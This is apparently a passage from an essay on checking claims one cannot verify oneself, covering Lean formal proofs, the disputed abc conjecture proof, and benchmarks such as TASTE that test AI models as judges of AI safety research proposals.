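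People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of a certain function, apart from known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly one half. If someone carelessly wrote the formal version to cover only real numbers between 0 and 1, it would be true and much easier to prove, because the function has no zeros there. Lean would accept the proof, but the proof would not establish the Riemann hypothesis. Readers also have to check the definitions that the statement uses, because a mistake in the definition of the function could cause the same problem.

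These checks take much less work than checking the proof. The statement is only a few lines long, and mathematicians can agree on it before anyone tries to prove it, so the prover can't choose a convenient wording. Lean can also list the axioms a proof depends on, which shows whether the author has assumed something extra or left a step unproved. The listener is still less able than the prover, but only needs to understand the statement, not the proof.

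Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture had no such check when it appeared. The conjecture is about whole numbers *a* and *b* that share no prime factor, and their sum *c*. Roughly, it says that the product of all the different primes that divide the three numbers is rarely much smaller than *c*. In 2012 Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted a proof of about 500 pages. It relied on a theory he had developed largely alone, and few other mathematicians could follow it.

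Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix were among those who tried to check the proof. They spent a week discussing it with Mochizuki in 2018 and left convinced that one step, Corollary 3.12, had a gap that nobody could repair. Mochizuki answered that they had misunderstood his theory by oversimplifying it. A journal based at his institute published the proof in 2021 without his taking part in the decision, but the disagreement continued.

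Scholze and Stix pointed to a single step as faulty, as an opponent is supposed to do in the theory of debate. This didn't settle the matter because other mathematicians couldn't judge that step without learning the theory around it. Most of them had to rely on the kinds of evidence Goldman lists. Scholze is one of the most distinguished mathematicians of his generation. Many of the proof's defenders had worked closely with Mochizuki, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the same number of independent endorsements would have been.

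The dispute was still unresolved in 2025, when Mochizuki himself proposed translating the theory into Lean. If a complete translation passed Lean's checks, mathematicians would have to accept the proof whether or not they understood it. A failed attempt would be less decisive, since his supporters could blame the translators. But it might show exactly which statement nobody could derive, and that statement would be easier to argue about than a 500-page proof.

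A proof checker can establish that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but not whether a witness is lying or a drug trial was properly run. For questions like these, a listener might turn to an AI judge, which reads ordinary language and can give an opinion on anything, though it is hard to know whether the opinion is any good.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task where nobody can look up the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them alone from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores were at least two points apart.

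Baig and colleagues estimated that other experienced researchers would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, but with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even that result is hard to distinguish from chance. Two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance although they were among the best at general AI agent tasks. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found two newer models near chance and one below it.

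The human verdicts are a shaky standard too. Before the discussions, Baig and colleagues put agreement between researchers at only 53%. Agreement rose to 68% for confident opinions after the discussions, partly because some people had misread a proposal the first time. A commenter on a copy of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The 77% also measures agreement among researchers, who could all be wrong about which project would succeed. A model with better judgement would score lower whenever it disagreed with the researchers.

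On some research tasks with measurable results, an AI model has outperformed human experts. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. A record like that would satisfy Goldman's test for tasks of the same kind. It is weaker evidence of how well a model judges proposals whose results nobody can measure, which are the ones where a listener most needs a judge.
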